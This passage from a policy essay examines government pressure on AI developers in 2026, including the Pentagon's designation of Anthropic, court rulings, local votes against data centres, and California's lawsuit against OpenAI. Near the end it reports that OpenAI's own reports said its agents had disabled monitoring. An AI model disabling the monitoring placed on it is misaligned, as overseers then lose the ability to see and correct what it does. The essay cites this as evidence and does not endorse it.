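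A subpoena can also be a punishment, because answering one costs money and exposes internal emails. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the commission's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticised Elon Musk's platform X, because the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. That case is a reason to examine the commission's motives, but it isn't evidence about the subpoenas of October 2026. Those would look retaliatory if the commission concentrated on a critic or asked for material unrelated to the suspected offence, instead of asking similar companies similar questions. Until the commission brings a case or closes the investigation, the subpoenas are weak evidence either way.

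In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Most were objecting to local costs, and the votes were not meant to enforce model safety or punish a developer for its position. Blocking a data centre does not make a company's models safer, and the company can train them somewhere else.

The votes are still hard to explain with the theory of structural power, because the voters themselves rejected the investment. They had good reason to, since a data centre employs few people once it is running and may raise its neighbours' bills. The 40 wins overstate the opposition, however, because such measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. Congress could also weaken the measures by passing the permitting bill it was considering that month.

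### How far economic weight protects a developer

Economic weight does not shield every developer from every government. Federal officials tried to impose a set of penalties on Anthropic that, the company told Lin, could together reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the management of vital technology during an active military conflict (quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). One supporting brief, from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), argued that the government's actions would destabilise markets, but the designation remained in force.

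This fits the sociologist Fred Block's view that business confidence constrains governments less in wartime. It also fits the narrower claim that federal officials avoid binding safety rules that would slow every AI developer at once. Neither the Pentagon's designation nor the local ballots created such a rule, and Trump refused to regulate the industry even though he attacked one company.

The protection seems to depend partly on what an agency is responsible for. The Pentagon is responsible for military operations and a state attorney general for enforcing the law, and neither is accountable for a fall in AI investment. In early September the Commerce secretary reportedly said that Anthropic had resolved its differences with the government, while the Pentagon kept the designation. But the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, so an agency responsible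 for trade and industry isn't always lenient.

Local voters and state officials have also been tougher than Congress. They bear less of the blame if national growth slows, and some of the downsides affect them more directly. California is an imperfect example, because it has passed a safety law and sued OpenAI even though it has more to lose from a decline in AI than any other state.

Anthropic's usefulness protected it more than its economic weight did. Within weeks of the ban, while Lin's injunction blocked the ban, agencies were preparing to use Mythos for cyber defence. Lin cited this as evidence that the agencies did not regard the company as a saboteur. A developer with an equally high share price but a less capable model might have had more trouble.

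### Whether fear of retaliation silences companies

Companies that want stricter rules may now hesitate to say so. In his memo, Amodei gave Anthropic's support for regulation as one reason for the administration's hostility. Other companies could be nervous about following his example even if they don't know whether he was right. After the ban, more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what might happen to companies associated with it.

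The technology industry objected to the government's actions, though often through intermediaries. TechNet and three other trade groups backed Anthropic in Industry Trade Associations (2026), a brief to the appeals court, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed one in their personal capacities. CCIA, one of the four trade groups, later warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. The warning may have come from a trade group because a group can voice such fears without exposing any one member, though trade groups often litigate for their members even when none of them is afraid.

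Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a company can campaign for strict AI laws as long as it accepts the Pentagon's contract terms. This gives developers only some protection, because a company that thinks a use is unsafe will often both say so and refuse to allow it. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

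Anthropic itself continued to speak out after the designation. It asked for a lower computing threshold, gave more money to a group that campaigns for safeguards, and in September called for a slowdown in AI development. But the federal bill it circulated in October was weaker than the one already before Congress. Anthropic may have been trying to avoid another fight with the administration, but commercial interest and the hope of getting something passed explain the draft equally well.

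Anthropic is also a poor guide to whether the penalty silences companies, since it had already been penalised and had an injunction against much of the penalty. Silence is more likely at a company that has a large federal contract and has never taken a public position. Such silence would leave few traces, but researchers could check whether developers that depend on federal contracts ask the federal government for weaker rules than they accept from the EU or California, and whether their requests changed after February 2026.

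If fear does keep such companies quiet, officials will hear mostly from companies that want lighter rules, since those companies face no comparable risk. The industry would look more united against regulation than it is, and an observer might attribute the silence to lobbying when the government had caused it.

California's suit could discourage openness in another way. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that voluntarily publishes such findings gives prosecutors evidence they wouldn't have if it had never looked. Using that evidence isn't retaliation, and a state can hardly ignore a public admission. But this disincentive is a good reason to require incident reports from every developer, so that the most candid company isn't the easiest to sue.
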